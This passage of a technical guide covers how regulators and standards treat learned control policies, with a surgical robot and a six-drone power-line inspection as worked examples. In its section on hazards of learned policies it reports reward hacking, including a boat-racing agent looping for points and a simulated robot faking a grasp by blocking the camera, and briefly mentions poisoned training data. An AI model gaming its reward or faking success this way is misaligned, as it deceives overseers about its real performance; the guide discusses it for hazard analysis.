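Each SAIL corresponds to a maximum rate at which the operation may go out of control. JARUS sets out these rates in a theoretical annex to SORA. The SAIL also determines who examines the design.

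| SAIL | Highest acceptable loss-of-control rate | Evidence about the design |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1 per 10 flight hours | The authority may accept the designer's statement |
| II | 1 per 100 | The same |
| III | 1 per 1,000 | The same |
| IV | 1 per 10,000 | Design verification report from EASA |
| V | 1 per 100,000 | Type certificate from EASA |
| VI | 1 per 1,000,000 | Type certificate from EASA |

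One loss of control per 100 flight hours meets the target of one death per million hours only if a loss of control kills someone no more than once in 10,000 times, which is the assumption behind class 3. The rate is per aircraft. Six drones accumulate 100 flight hours in less than 17 hours, so a team with six drones losing control at this rate would lose control of one about every two or three working days. A power company would probably demand a much lower rate for its own reasons.

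The operator does not normally have to measure this rate. EASA says the SAIL "is not quantitative" and expresses it as a set of safety objectives, assuming that an operation that meets them will stay below the rate.

"Loss of control" covers any situation whose outcome depends largely on luck or that no contingency procedure can handle. It includes leaving the permitted volume and any unplanned flight termination, even inside the volume. The definition therefore matters when designing a learned controller. If a safety monitor cuts the motors whenever the policy misbehaves, every cut counts as a loss of control, whereas the operation remains in control if the monitor makes the drone land by a planned contingency procedure.

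### Containment and safety objectives

Step 8 covers the risk that a drone flies away. The operator assesses the surrounding land out to the distance the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, or 5 km if that is greater. Example B's drones could fly 3.6 km in that time, so the 5 km minimum applies. At SAIL II, low containment is enough for a drone of this size if that land averages fewer than 50,000 people per square kilometre and no crowd of 40,000 or more gathers within 1 km of the flight. The land around a rural power line will nearly always meet both conditions.

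Step 9 lists 17 operational safety objectives. At low robustness the operator declares that it meets the objective, at medium it normally also submits evidence, and at high the authority or its delegate verifies the claim. These six objectives have the most bearing on example B:

| Objective | SAIL II | SAIL III | SAIL IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating procedures | Medium | High | High |
| Training of the remote crew | Low | Medium | Medium |
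| Human factors evaluation of the pilot's interface | Low | Low | Medium |
| Design for system safety and reliability | Not required | Low | Medium |
| Design for adverse weather and other conditions | Not required | Medium | High |
| Essential components built to an airworthiness design standard | Not required | Not required | Medium |

At SAIL II, the operator has to show the authority compliance with only 11 of the 17 operational safety objectives. Of those 11, only the objective on procedures requires more than low robustness. None of the 17 is about machine learning.

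EASA refers applicants at SAIL II to further guidance on the reliability objective if the design has "novel or complex features" with very little operating experience. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning to fly six drones fits that description, so the developer should expect questions about reliability at SAIL II and prepare the evidence that SAIL III would require.

In step 10 the operator assembles a safety portfolio, which links each claim to its evidence. EASA advises showing the authority the results of steps 1 to 9 before collecting that evidence. This makes sense for example B because a disagreement about sheltering would change most of the list.

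### What SORA leaves out

SORA allows for operations with several drones at once. It requires one pilot to be responsible for a flight but sets no maximum number of drones per pilot, and it also allows for highly automated flights in which a pilot cannot intervene. But it does not yet assess the risk of drones colliding with each other. EASA leaves that to a future revision and expects operators to have their own method of keeping their drones apart.

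For drones that fly relative to one another, as in a light show, EASA also recommends working with the authority to adapt SORA and looking for common-mode failures, in which one cause affects several aircraft. For example, if six drones run the same policy and a gust from an unfamiliar direction makes one respond badly, the other five may respond badly too.

SORA also excludes damage to critical infrastructure, so it does not cover a drone hitting a power line and cutting off a town's electricity. Example B therefore needs a separate risk assessment with the owner of the line.

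### The American route

In the United States, most commercial operators of drones under 55 pounds (25 kg) fly under Part 107 of the aviation regulations. Part 107 does not require an airworthiness certificate, so the FAA does not have to examine the design of the control software before a drone can fly. Instead, the rules restrict how the drone is flown. The pilot or an observer must be able to see the drone, and one person may not act as pilot for more than one drone at a time.

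Example B breaks both restrictions. Its operator can apply for waivers, which the FAA grants if the applicant shows that the operation can be safe under the waiver's conditions. The operator would have to explain how one pilot supervises six aircraft and how the drones avoid other traffic. A waiver covers only the operation that its holder described in the application, so a second company with identical drones has to apply for its own.

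A manufacturer can also seek a type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design. Operators mostly need this for heavier drones or for work that Part 107 does not allow, such as carrying other people's goods over long distances. The FAA gave Matternet's M2 delivery drone a type certificate in 2022, based largely on flight tests of its durability and reliability. Such tests suit a learned policy better than a code review would. But certification takes much longer than a waiver, and a 4 kg inspection drone does not need it.

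The FAA intends to replace case-by-case permission for flights beyond visual line of sight with a general rule, Part 108. It proposed the rule on 7 August 2025 and by law must issue the final version by 7 December 2026 (Ryan, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 2026). The White House office that reviews regulations received the final text on 10 July and still had it on 3 December. In January, AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026) had suggested that the rule could be ready by the end of March. The final text was not public when the FAA sent it for review (Harrison, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, 2026), so only the proposal shows what it may contain.

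The proposal would suit example B better than Part 107. It covers aerial surveying at or below 400 feet from controlled launch sites with FAA-approved boundaries, and this would probably include power-line inspection. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* and Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight* summarise these terms.

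It also assumes that the drones largely fly themselves. Responsibility would move from an individual pilot to the operating company, which would appoint an operations supervisor and flight coordinators to oversee the flights. A surveying company with a permit, the simpler of two kinds of authorisation, could have up to 25 active drones. This limit applies to the company's fleet, not to the number of drones one coordinator may watch. The manufacturer would declare that its design meets consensus standards the FAA has accepted, instead of obtaining a type certificate. For a learned policy, much would then depend on how those standards cover machine learning, if they do.

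The most disputed part concerns right of way. In some circumstances, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically would have to give way to a drone, though not near airports, in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened comments on this in January 2026, and Ryan reports that the US Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. If the FAA keeps the provision, example B's drones would mainly have to detect aircraft that broadcast their position, which is easier than using a camera to spot those that don't.

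Until the rule takes effect, the operator needs the two waivers.

### EASA's proposals on machine learning

EASA is writing rules on AI separately from SORA, in a project that began as a response to the AI Act. A manufacturer of a surgical robot will have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. In aviation, Article 108 of the Act instead obliges the EU to take those requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, so similar requirements reach a drone developer only through aviation law.

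EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains general specifications on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems at levels 1 and 2 of EASA's AI scale. It covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known correct answers, and unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in data without such answers. EASA has left reinforcement learning for a later extension. *Future Trends in UAS Technology*, a summary by the drone website 120magl, lists further exclusions, including systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that continue to learn in service.

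Example B's policy is frozen, so the ban on learning in service would not affect it. The proposal would still not cover it if the developer trained it by reinforcement learning or if EASA placed the operation at level 3.

EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit the general specifications into the rules for each part of aviation. It had not appeared by September, when EASA had still not responded to public comments on the first, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The second proposal matters more to drone operators because the project may amend regulations 2019/947 on drone operations and 2019/945 on the drones themselves. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* lists both regulations and bases the work on EASA's 2024 concept paper, which does not cover reinforcement learning. The second proposal could therefore bring machine learning into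 the drone rules and still leave out example B.

National authorities need not wait for it. In its paper for the Asian and Pacific conference, EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants about the system's intended function, operating limits, human role, data sources, test evidence and in-service monitoring before discussing a detailed approval route. An operator applying at SAIL II could answer those questions in the first meeting, even if the authority does not ask them.

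### The joint industry standard

Developers would normally look to an industry standard for the details that regulations omit. In 2019, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe set up a joint committee to write one for machine learning, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes the draft as it stood in August 2025. The standard treats the trained model and the processing of its data as one unit, a "machine learning constituent", with its own requirements and tests. Conventional aviation standards continue to apply to everything around it. It covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft but has three limits that matter here:

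- The model must have learned under supervision and must not change in service.
- A failure of the function must not require a design assurance level above C, which excludes functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.
- Human factors and information security are out of scope, although separate groups are working on both.

Issue 1 does not offer an accepted method for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which the committee intends to cover in a second issue. The committee hoped to publish Issue 1 in June 2026, after a second ballot in March, but the first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments and the committee warned that the schedule could change. A developer should check which version is current before citing it.

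A developer might get closer to the standard by changing the training method. Imitation learning is a form of supervised learning, since every recorded state comes with the action the expert took. The developer could even train one policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator and then train a second network, the one that flies, to copy it. The second network would technically be a supervised model. A regulator may not accept that reasoning, because the network still controls what it encounters next and the standard was written mainly for systems such as image recognition. It would be worth raising the question with the regulator early.

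### How the FAA and EASA differ

*Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes the two agencies' policies as complementary but "presently different", and recommends either harmonising them or finding practical ways for them to coexist.

The FAA and EASA treat example B differently mainly because they classify learned systems differently. The FAA mainly distinguishes frozen systems from those that keep learning, so training by reinforcement learning does not put example B in a group that is harder to approve. EASA classifies systems by how much the human still does and, for now, by which training technique the developer used. Under those criteria, example B is outside EASA's current proposal.

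EASA is writing specifications for AI that cover ethics as well as safety, while the FAA is relying on its existing regulations and looking for new ways to show compliance, including industry standards. An American applicant therefore has fewer AI-specific documents to comply with but more to negotiate for each project. A European applicant can read what EASA is likely to want, though the part on reinforcement learning is only a consultation draft.

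A company that wants to sell in both markets should probably organise its evidence around the EASA material, which is more detailed, and reuse that evidence for the FAA. This does not guarantee that either agency will accept it.

### What example B can do today

In Europe, the operator of example B can apply for an authorisation at SAIL II. SORA does not prohibit a learned controller, and the national authority may accept the designer's own statement about the design. In the United States, the operator can apply for waivers from the line-of-sight rule and the limit of one drone per pilot. Neither route requires approval of the neural network as a component. Either authority can refuse the application or add conditions, such as fewer drones or more staff.

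This order is reasonable because the two approvals require different evidence. To approve the operation, an authority needs to know how much harm a failure could do and how often failures may happen. Empty land, a light drone and a flight path away from other aircraft limit the harm, so the authority can tolerate a fairly high failure rate. Approving the component would require confidence in the network itself, possibly for use where a failure would be much worse.

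The advantage disappears quickly as the surroundings get busier. Suppose the same team inspects a line at the edge of a town. Low-level airspace over a populated area is normally ARC-c, which puts the operation at SAIL IV or higher, regardless of how few people the drones endanger on the ground. EASA must then verify the design, essential components must meet an airworthiness design standard, and the acceptable loss-of-control rate falls from one in 100 hours to one in 10,000. Although the drones and the policy are unchanged, EASA must now decide whether the training was good enough, and it has no finished guidance for doing so.

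## Finding the hazards and turning them into requirements

Every approval route requires a hazard analysis, which is a systematic search for the ways a system can cause harm and for their causes. The developer first needs to state the operating limits, meaning the patients, tissue, weather, airspace and speeds the policy is intended for. EASA wants evidence that an AI system performs safely "within its declared operational domain", so good results outside those limits don't count.

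### Operating limits

EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning distinguishes the operational domain, which describes the conditions for the whole system, from the operational design domain, which describes those for the machine-learning component. The operational design domain is more detailed because the developer uses it to decide what training data to collect. For example, a drone's operational domain might give a maximum wind speed, while the component's operational design domain also specifies gusts, glare and the types of pylon.

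Each limit needs a way to detect that the system has left it. The values below are invented for illustration.

| Example | Limit | How to detect a breach |
|---|---|---|
| A | Adults with no earlier surgery in the same area | Staff check the patient's records beforehand |
| A | Pull on the tissue of no more than 3 newtons (N) | Force sensor on the instrument |
| A | Tissue and lighting similar to the training images | Software compares each image with the training data |
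| B | Wind of no more than 8 m/s | Estimate from how far the drone tilts to hold its position |
| B | Position known to within 2 m | The navigation unit's own error estimate |

EASA warns that monitoring an image input can be much harder than monitoring a single number. One option it suggests is an out-of-distribution discriminator, software that checks whether an input resembles the training data.

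Luettig and colleagues built a simple detector of this kind into ADIMA, an experimental system that identifies the lights connected to an aircraft's electronics. A neural network compresses each set of electrical measurements into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original. It does this well for familiar inputs and badly for strange ones. The score is the mean squared error,

(1/*n*) Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ)²,

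where *x*ᵢ is one of *n* measurements and *x̂*ᵢ is its reconstruction. ADIMA goes on to identify the device only if the error is small enough.

Choosing the threshold means balancing false alarms against missed unfamiliar images. If a detector in example A wrongly rejected one image in 10,000 and the camera supplied 20 images a second, the surgeon would get a false alarm about every eight minutes and might start ignoring them. A more tolerant threshold would let more unfamiliar images through. No threshold helps with a danger the camera can't see, such as an artery that takes an unusual course behind the tissue. The surgical team would have to look for that on a scan before the operation.

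EASA also expects a planned response for when limits are exceeded. If an input is outside the component's limits but within the system's, another function can take over. For example, a conventional autopilot could fly the drone while glare blinds the policy's camera. If conditions are outside the system's own limits, the system can't do its job, so alerts and procedures have to keep people safe. Switching off may not be safe, because in example A the robot could drop tissue into the path of the surgeon's scissors.

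### Risk management for medical devices

Manufacturers of medical devices analyse hazards under ISO 14971. It has a precise vocabulary, shown here with example A.

| Term | Meaning | Example A |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The moving instrument |
| Hazardous situation | Circumstances that expose someone to the hazard | The tip moves towards the vessel with no room to stop |
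| Harm | Injury or damage | A torn vessel |
| Severity | How bad the harm is | Life-threatening bleeding |
| Probability | How likely the harm is | The chance of a tear per operation |
| Risk control | A measure that reduces the risk | A limit on the tip's speed near the vessel |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after control | A tear despite the limit |

Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The manufacturer decides in advance what risk is acceptable, estimates the risk of each hazardous situation, adds controls where necessary and estimates again. It must then show that the device's benefits outweigh the overall residual risk, and it keeps checking the controls after the device goes on sale. ISO 14971 ranks controls in order of priority, with safer design first, then protective measures, then warnings and training. A warning is the weakest control because it depends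 on a busy person noticing it.

In June, ISO (2026) published ISO/TS 24971-2, the machine-learning supplement to ISO 14971. It builds on AAMI TIR34971, which was the closest thing to consensus guidance for three years, according to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026). The supplement adds no requirements to ISO 14971. It includes an annex on autonomy and a 15-row table that traces hazards such as poor data, overfitting and excessive trust to harms and possible controls.

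The supplement has limits when applied to a control policy. It excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. According to NSF, it also seldom explains how to measure a risk, and it suits models with a bounded set of outputs and a definable right answer. A model that detects tumours in scans fits that description, but a policy that holds tissue does not, because many different movements can do so equally well. The developer of example A can use the table to start its own list but shouldn't treat it as complete.

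### Functional hazard assessment in aviation

In aviation, SAE International's ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft and systems, and its ARP4761A covers their safety assessment. Aerospace America reports that people call the two documents the "what to do" and "how to do it" books.

Under ARP4761A, engineers do a functional hazard assessment early, first for the whole aircraft and then for each system, to inform the safety requirements (*A Call for Functional Hazard Assessment*). They list what the system does, ask how each function could go wrong and grade the effect as catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or of no safety effect. The grade determines the design assurance level and the acceptable probability of the failure per flight hour. On a large airliner, a catastrophic failure should happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

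Luettig and colleagues' assessment of ADIMA shows that the grade depends on the consequences, not the type of error. If ADIMA detects nothing, the effect on cabin lighting has no safety significance because the emergency lights still work, but the same failure in the emergency lights is hazardous. If it mistakes one colour of light for another, nobody is in danger. If it mistakes another device for a light and sends power to it, the device could catch fire, so they grade that error catastrophic.

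In example B, one function is "keep clear of the power line". A drone could fail at this by not turning away, turning the wrong way or swerving when nothing is there. The operator doesn't have to follow ARP4754B to fly at SAIL II. SAE International developed the guidelines in the context of the rules for large aeroplanes and says only that they may apply under others. The method is still an easy way to find out which functions matter most.

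### Accidents in which no part fails

After grading the effects, engineers look for causes, traditionally by asking which parts could break. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Failure modes and effects analysis works forwards from the ways each part can fail to the effects of those failures. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) argues that both methods assume that accidents result from failures and that engineers can study the parts separately. These assumptions suit valves and relays better than software.

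One example is the Mars Polar Lander. Its software was supposed to shut down the descent engines when sensors in the legs detected touchdown. Engineers expected the sensors to also produce false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this. The software treated a false signal as a touchdown and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The sensors, engines and software all did what their designers had specified.

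A learned policy can cause the same kind of accident. Suppose the instrument in example A pulls on tissue and drags the vessel closer, and the policy continues because it has never encountered this in training. The camera, computer and motors all work, so a list of component failures would not include this accident. A functional hazard assessment could include "moves the wrong way" as a failure, but it would not explain why the policy did so.

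### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for unsafe commands first and asks about their causes afterwards. It has four steps.

1. Define the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them and the constraints that would prevent the hazards. STPA uses "hazard" differently from ISO 14971, for a state of the whole system that leads to a loss in the worst circumstances.
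2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to what, and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, identify the circumstances in which it would be unsafe.
4. Work out why the controller might give that command, or why the machine might not carry out a safe command properly.

In step 3, the analyst considers four ways a command can be unsafe. The controller may fail to give it when it is needed; give it when it causes a hazard; give it too early, too late or in the wrong order; or, if the command is continuous, stop it too soon or continue it for too long.

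Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more. Leveson devised the method, so independent comparisons are valuable. Bumgardner's *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator* compares STPA with traditional test hazard analysis on a remotely piloted aircraft, so it is a useful precedent for example B.

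No general rule requires STPA for either example, but developers can now cite a standard for it, SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025). Civil aviation has been slower to accept STPA. A separate SAE document would explain how to use it alongside ARP4761A and ARP4754B. *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance* (Thomas, March 2025) reports that 48 of 80 voters approved that document in a ballot, 12 fewer than it needed.

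### Example A: "move the tip"

The main loss in example A is injury to the patient. Three hazards could lead to it:

- **H-1:** the instrument touches the vessel.
- **H-2:** the instrument pulls tissue harder than the tissue can bear.
- **H-3:** held tissue moves into the surgeon's cutting path.

The constraints are the reverse of these, for instance that the instrument must not touch the vessel.

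In the control structure, the surgeon starts and stops the policy, and the policy commands the speed and direction of the arm's tip. The camera, force sensor and joint sensors send feedback to the policy, and the surgeon watches the video. The command "move the tip" can be unsafe in all four ways.

| Type | Unsafe command | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The policy doesn't move the tip when the tissue is slipping | H-3 |
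| Given | The policy moves the tip towards the vessel when there is no room to stop | H-1 |
| Wrong timing | The policy follows the patient's breathing too late, after the tissue has become tight | H-2 |
| Wrong duration | The policy keeps pulling after the tissue has reached its limit | H-2 |

In step 4, the analyst looks for reasons. The policy might move the tip towards the vessel because smoke from a cutting tool hides the vessel, because the vessel has moved since the last clear image, or because training rewarded a wider view of the tissue. The arm might also overshoot even when the command is safe.

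The developer can now write requirements with numbers. The figures are again illustrative, and a real developer would have to measure them. Suppose the arm needs 0.15 seconds to stop, the policy may use an image up to 0.2 seconds old, the camera locates the vessel to within 1 mm, and breathing moves the vessel at up to 5 mm/s. At 20 mm/s, the tip travels 3 mm while stopping. The vessel can move 1.75 mm in the 0.35 seconds between the image and the stop. These two distances and the camera error add up to 5.75 mm, which the developer rounds up to 6 mm.

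Suppose bench tests show that the tissue can bear a pulling force of 3 N and that its resistance rises by 0.2 N for each millimetre of stretch. The 3 mm stopping distance adds 0.6 N, so the policy has to command a stop by 2.4 N.

1. When the measured distance to the vessel is 6 mm or less, the arm must not accept a command that brings the tip closer.
2. When the force reaches 2.4 N, the arm must stop pulling.
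3. When the latest clear image of the vessel is more than 0.2 seconds old, the tip must stop and the system must alert the surgeon.

A tester can check all three requirements without knowing the network's weights. A monitor outside the policy can also enforce these requirements, as the section on limiting the policy's actions explains.

The requirements can interfere with each other. If the tip stops under the third requirement and the patient breathes in, the force on the tissue may exceed 3 N, so the arm must be able to give way. The 6 mm margin may also be too wide for the operation. Slowing the tip to 5 mm/s would reduce its stopping distance to 0.75 mm and the margin to 3.5 mm, but it would also slow retraction.

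The developer should also set the acceptance criteria for each test at this stage. ISO (2026) warns in the final draft of its supplement that test results could influence criteria set at the end of development.

### Example B: "change course"

For the drones, the losses include injury to people on the ground, a collision with a crewed aircraft and damage to the line. It is unsafe for the policy not to command a course change when a gust pushes a drone towards the wires, or to command a new course that crosses them. It is also unsafe for the command to come too late to avoid a helicopter, or for the drone to keep turning until it leaves the permitted airspace. A course change that is safe for one drone may put it in another's way, which the section on several drones covers.

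Suppose a drone takes half a second to react, brakes at 4 m/s² and knows its position to within 2 m. If it flies towards the line at speed *v*, the distance it needs is

*d* = 0.5*v* + *v*²/8 + 2.

At 10 m/s, this comes to 19.5 m. If the inspection requires flying 8 m from the wires, the drone can't approach at full speed. At 5 m/s it needs about 7.6 m, so one requirement would be that a drone 8 m from the wires must not move towards them faster than 5 m/s. The operator can use the same formula for the edge of the permitted airspace.

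### Hazards particular to learned policies

Step 4 of STPA is where most of the hazards peculiar to learned policies appear, because they are reasons for giving a wrong command.

One hazard is a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. In 2016, OpenAI trained a policy to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The policy learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, and the boat repeatedly caught fire and hit other boats, yet on average it scored about 20% more than human players. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to grasp objects, with a reward based on people's judgements of video clips. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

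This second case closely resembles example A. If the reward depends on how much of the surgical site the camera can see, a policy can get a higher reward by pulling tissue harder than necessary, or by pressing it against something outside the camera's view. An analyst should therefore check whether the reward would favour each unsafe command. The developer should also measure the danger separately from the reward, for instance with a force sensor.

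Unfamiliar inputs are another cause. EASA distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the data or in the description of the operating limits, from aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness such as sensor noise. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty. If a drone's training data has no pictures of a certain type of pylon, the developer can add some, but more pictures will not remove noise from the drone's camera.

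Perception errors are especially dangerous in a controller because they turn directly into movement. Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues write in *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation* that misaligning an image with the patient's body by as little as 0.2 mm could damage vessels in heart surgery. Their draft gives no reference for that figure, and a reviewer has asked for one, so a developer should not use it as a requirement. The tolerable error depends on the operation, and in example A it is part of the 6 mm margin.

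A policy's actions can also change abruptly. Suppose a drone can pass a pylon on either side, and slight camera noise makes the policy alternate between left and right. Each command may be within the speed limit, but the sequence can still shake the drone or fly it into the pylon. A developer can limit the change between successive commands, but has to exempt emergency stops. Without that exemption, a limit of 2 mm/s per step at 20 steps a second would mean the tip in example A needed half a second to stop from full speed, instead of the 0.15 seconds assumed for the 6 mm margin.

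Finally, a policy that learns during use may no longer be the one the developer analysed. Both examples avoid this problem because their policies are frozen. According to NSF, ISO's supplement for medical devices treats learning during use separately from planned retraining.

An attacker could also cause an unsafe command by tampering with the training data or the policy's inputs. SAE International's *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (ARP4761A, 2023) does not cover security threats, so the developer needs a separate security assessment. EASA says that no protection has proved effective in all cases and that a machine-learning system's defences may weaken faster than those of ordinary aviation technology. It therefore recommends designing the system to fail safely if an attack succeeds.

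### Can anyone assign a probability to a policy's error?

ISO 14971 defines risk partly by probability, and aviation sets maximum failure rates. Critics object that nobody can supply such a number for a learned policy. Engineers can measure how fast motors wear out by testing many of them, whereas a frozen policy normally gives the same answer to the same input every time, so whether it errs depends on the situation. A developer can estimate how often the policy errs in a sample of operations, but that rate applies only to operations like those in the sample.

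If a medical device manufacturer can't estimate the probability of harm, ISO 14971 requires it to list the possible consequences and use them to evaluate and control the risk. IEC 62304, the medical software standard, goes further by requiring the manufacturer to assume that the software will fail when assigning its safety class.

The same reasoning works for the policy in example A if we assume that it sends the tip towards the vessel in every operation. If an independent limiter fails to stop the tip once in 10,000 operations, and one contact in ten tears the vessel, a tear happens once in 100,000 operations. This calculation doesn't require an error rate for the policy, but the limiter must be independent of the policy. If both use the same camera, smoke can make both fail at once, and multiplying the two figures no longer gives the right answer.

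Aviation safety assessments also traditionally assign failure rates to hardware but not to software, and rely on a disciplined development process to keep software errors rare enough. For machine learning, however, EASA's concept paper proposes a way to estimate the failure probability where an assessment needs numbers. The developer measures the error on known data, adds a margin for the expected drop in performance on new data, and uses the result as a cautious estimate.

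EASA acknowledges that such errors are averages and that linking machine-learning probabilities to safety analysis is "challenging". The method does not cover reinforcement learning, and any control policy is a harder case because its actions affect its later inputs. For now, EASA limits the consequences of a bad estimate by refusing machine-learning components at design assurance levels A and B.

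Even hardware estimates can be badly wrong. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries. The manufacturer calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

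## Documenting how the policy was trained

The hazard analysis for example A produced requirements such as stopping the tip 6 mm from the vessel. In ordinary software, an engineer could point to the code that meets each one. For a learned policy, the closest substitute is a record of what the policy was trained on, which behaviour was rewarded and how the policy performed in new situations.

EASA calls this kind of evidence "learning assurance." According to mefby, the agency's latest draft treats the operating limits as a "proxy" for traceability. If nobody can trace an output to a rule, the developer can at least show that the policy produced it within its declared limits.

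### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw software development as a V. The left side goes down from requirements to code, and the right side goes back up through the tests for each level. EASA adds a second V for learning, making a W. The first V produces a trained model, and the second puts that model on the machine's own computer.

Suppose example B includes a component that recognises pylons in photographs. The component is trained by supervised learning, which suits the process well. The figures in the table are invented.

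| Step | What the developer does | What the step must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Derives the component's requirements and operating limits from those of the whole system | Requirements for the model ("find 99% of pylons within 50 m") and for the data ("500 photographs of each pylon type") |
| Data management | Collects, labels and checks photographs, then divides them into sets for training, tuning and testing | The data sets, with records of their sources, labels and coverage |
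| Model training | Chooses a type of network and its settings, then trains it | The model, a training log and an estimate of its error on new data |
| Learning verification | Tests the model on photographs kept out of training, including difficult ones | A result for each requirement, and evidence that small changes in the input do not upset the model |
| Implementation | Converts the model to run on the drone's computer | The converted model and an analysis of what the conversion changed |
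| Verification on the target hardware | Repeats the tests on that computer | Accuracy, running time and memory use, compared with the original model |

The process also includes an independent check of the data and the learning, as EASA notes in a report on its machine-learning research project, MLEAP.

One demand that *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) attributes to EASA is a generalisation bound, a limit on how badly the model may perform on data it has not met. For a finished model tested on *n* independent examples, a simple version is

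true error ≤ observed error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*),

where δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. If the pylon detector makes errors on 1% of 10,000 test photographs and δ is 1%, the true error is at most about 2.5%. The bound holds only for photographs from the same mix of conditions as the test set.

EASA sets objectives for each step. However, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* points out that no regulatory guidelines specify the tools and methods for meeting them. EASA started MLEAP to identify practical ones.

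### What reinforcement learning lacks

According to mefby's summary of EASA's latest draft, which covers reinforcement learning, the first V now manages "data, scenarios and knowledge". Scenarios are the counterpart of a data set when a policy learns in a simulator. But EASA's September conference paper, which discusses AI in general, still suggests that authorities ask how applicants selected and labelled their data sets, and a developer who used reinforcement learning has no labels to describe.

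The requirements, implementation and hardware steps need little change. Most of the difficulty is in the three steps between requirements and implementation.

| What the W-shaped process expects | What reinforcement learning has | Evidence that could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed data set | A simulator that responds to the policy's actions | The exact simulator version, and a list of scenarios with the range and frequency of each condition |
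| A correct label for each input | A reward | The reward code, a reason for each term, and a search for behaviour that scores well but breaks a requirement |
| A separate test set | More episodes from the same simulator | Anatomies or terrain that the developer kept out of training |
| A stable training process | Results that vary between runs | Results from every run, then new tests of the chosen policy |
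| Known coverage of the operating limits | Coverage that depends on what the policy tries | A log of the states it visited, compared with the operating limits |
| A bound from independent examples | Steps that depend on one another | A bound on failures per complete operation or flight |

None of these replacements is a binding requirement.

The last row greatly affects the margin in the formula above. At 20 steps a second, a 100-second retraction has 2,000 steps, so 10,000 recorded steps come from only five operations. Using *n* = 5 instead of 10,000 increases the margin from 1.5 to 68 percentage points.

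Coverage is a problem because the policy generates its own training data. It explores by sometimes trying actions other than the one it currently rates best. If touching the vessel greatly reduces the reward, the policy in example A soon stays away from it and collects little data on situations where the vessel is close. The developer can correct this by starting some episodes with the tip already near the vessel.

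Rare combinations of conditions need similar treatment. If strong wind, glare and poor positioning each occur in 5% of example B's training flights, independently of one another, all three occur together in one flight in 8,000, or about a dozen flights in 100,000. A list showing that training included all three conditions would be accurate but misleading, because it would not show how rarely they occurred together.

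### Variation between training runs

A training program uses random numbers to set the initial weights, choose scenarios and explore. These numbers are generated from a starting number called the random seed. Changing only the seed can produce a noticeably different policy. In a 2018 paper, Peter Henderson and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings but different seeds. They averaged the runs in two groups of five, and the two learning curves differed so much that they could have come from different algorithms.

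Choosing the best of several training runs makes the chosen policy's test results look better than they should. Suppose ten seeds all produce policies that touch the vessel in 2% of operations, and the developer tests each policy in 100 simulated operations. The chance that at least one policy has no contacts in its tests is about 76%. The developer should therefore test the chosen policy again in new scenarios and report the rejected runs, even though the seed no longer affects a policy that is frozen after training.

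The spread between runs also indicates how likely retraining is to succeed. If eight of ten seeds give a usable policy, a later update will probably work. If only one does, the developer may not be able to produce another as good.

Recording the random seed does not guarantee that training can be repeated exactly, because graphics processors can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding errors, so the developer also needs to archive the trained weights.

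### The TU Delft guidelines

*Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, Delft University of Technology, 2024) proposes requirements specifically for reinforcement learning. It assigns each application a level from A to D according to its autonomy and the worst foreseeable consequence of failure. A failure could cause many deaths at level A, deaths at level B, and injuries to a few people at level C. At level D, a failure reduces safety margins, but a human operator can compensate. These levels are different from aviation's design assurance levels, which use similar letters.

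An applicant at one level must also meet the requirements of the levels below it, and in case of doubt must assume the more serious level. These are some of the requirements:

| Level | Training environment | Simulated machine | Actions | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | The applicant declares that it fairly represents real operations | The applicant declares that it fairly represents the real one | No illegal actions in the most common states | The applicant declares that existing functions will not suffer |
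| C | Proof of good similarity | Use cases support the declaration | No illegal actions in common sequences either | Extensive robustness tests |
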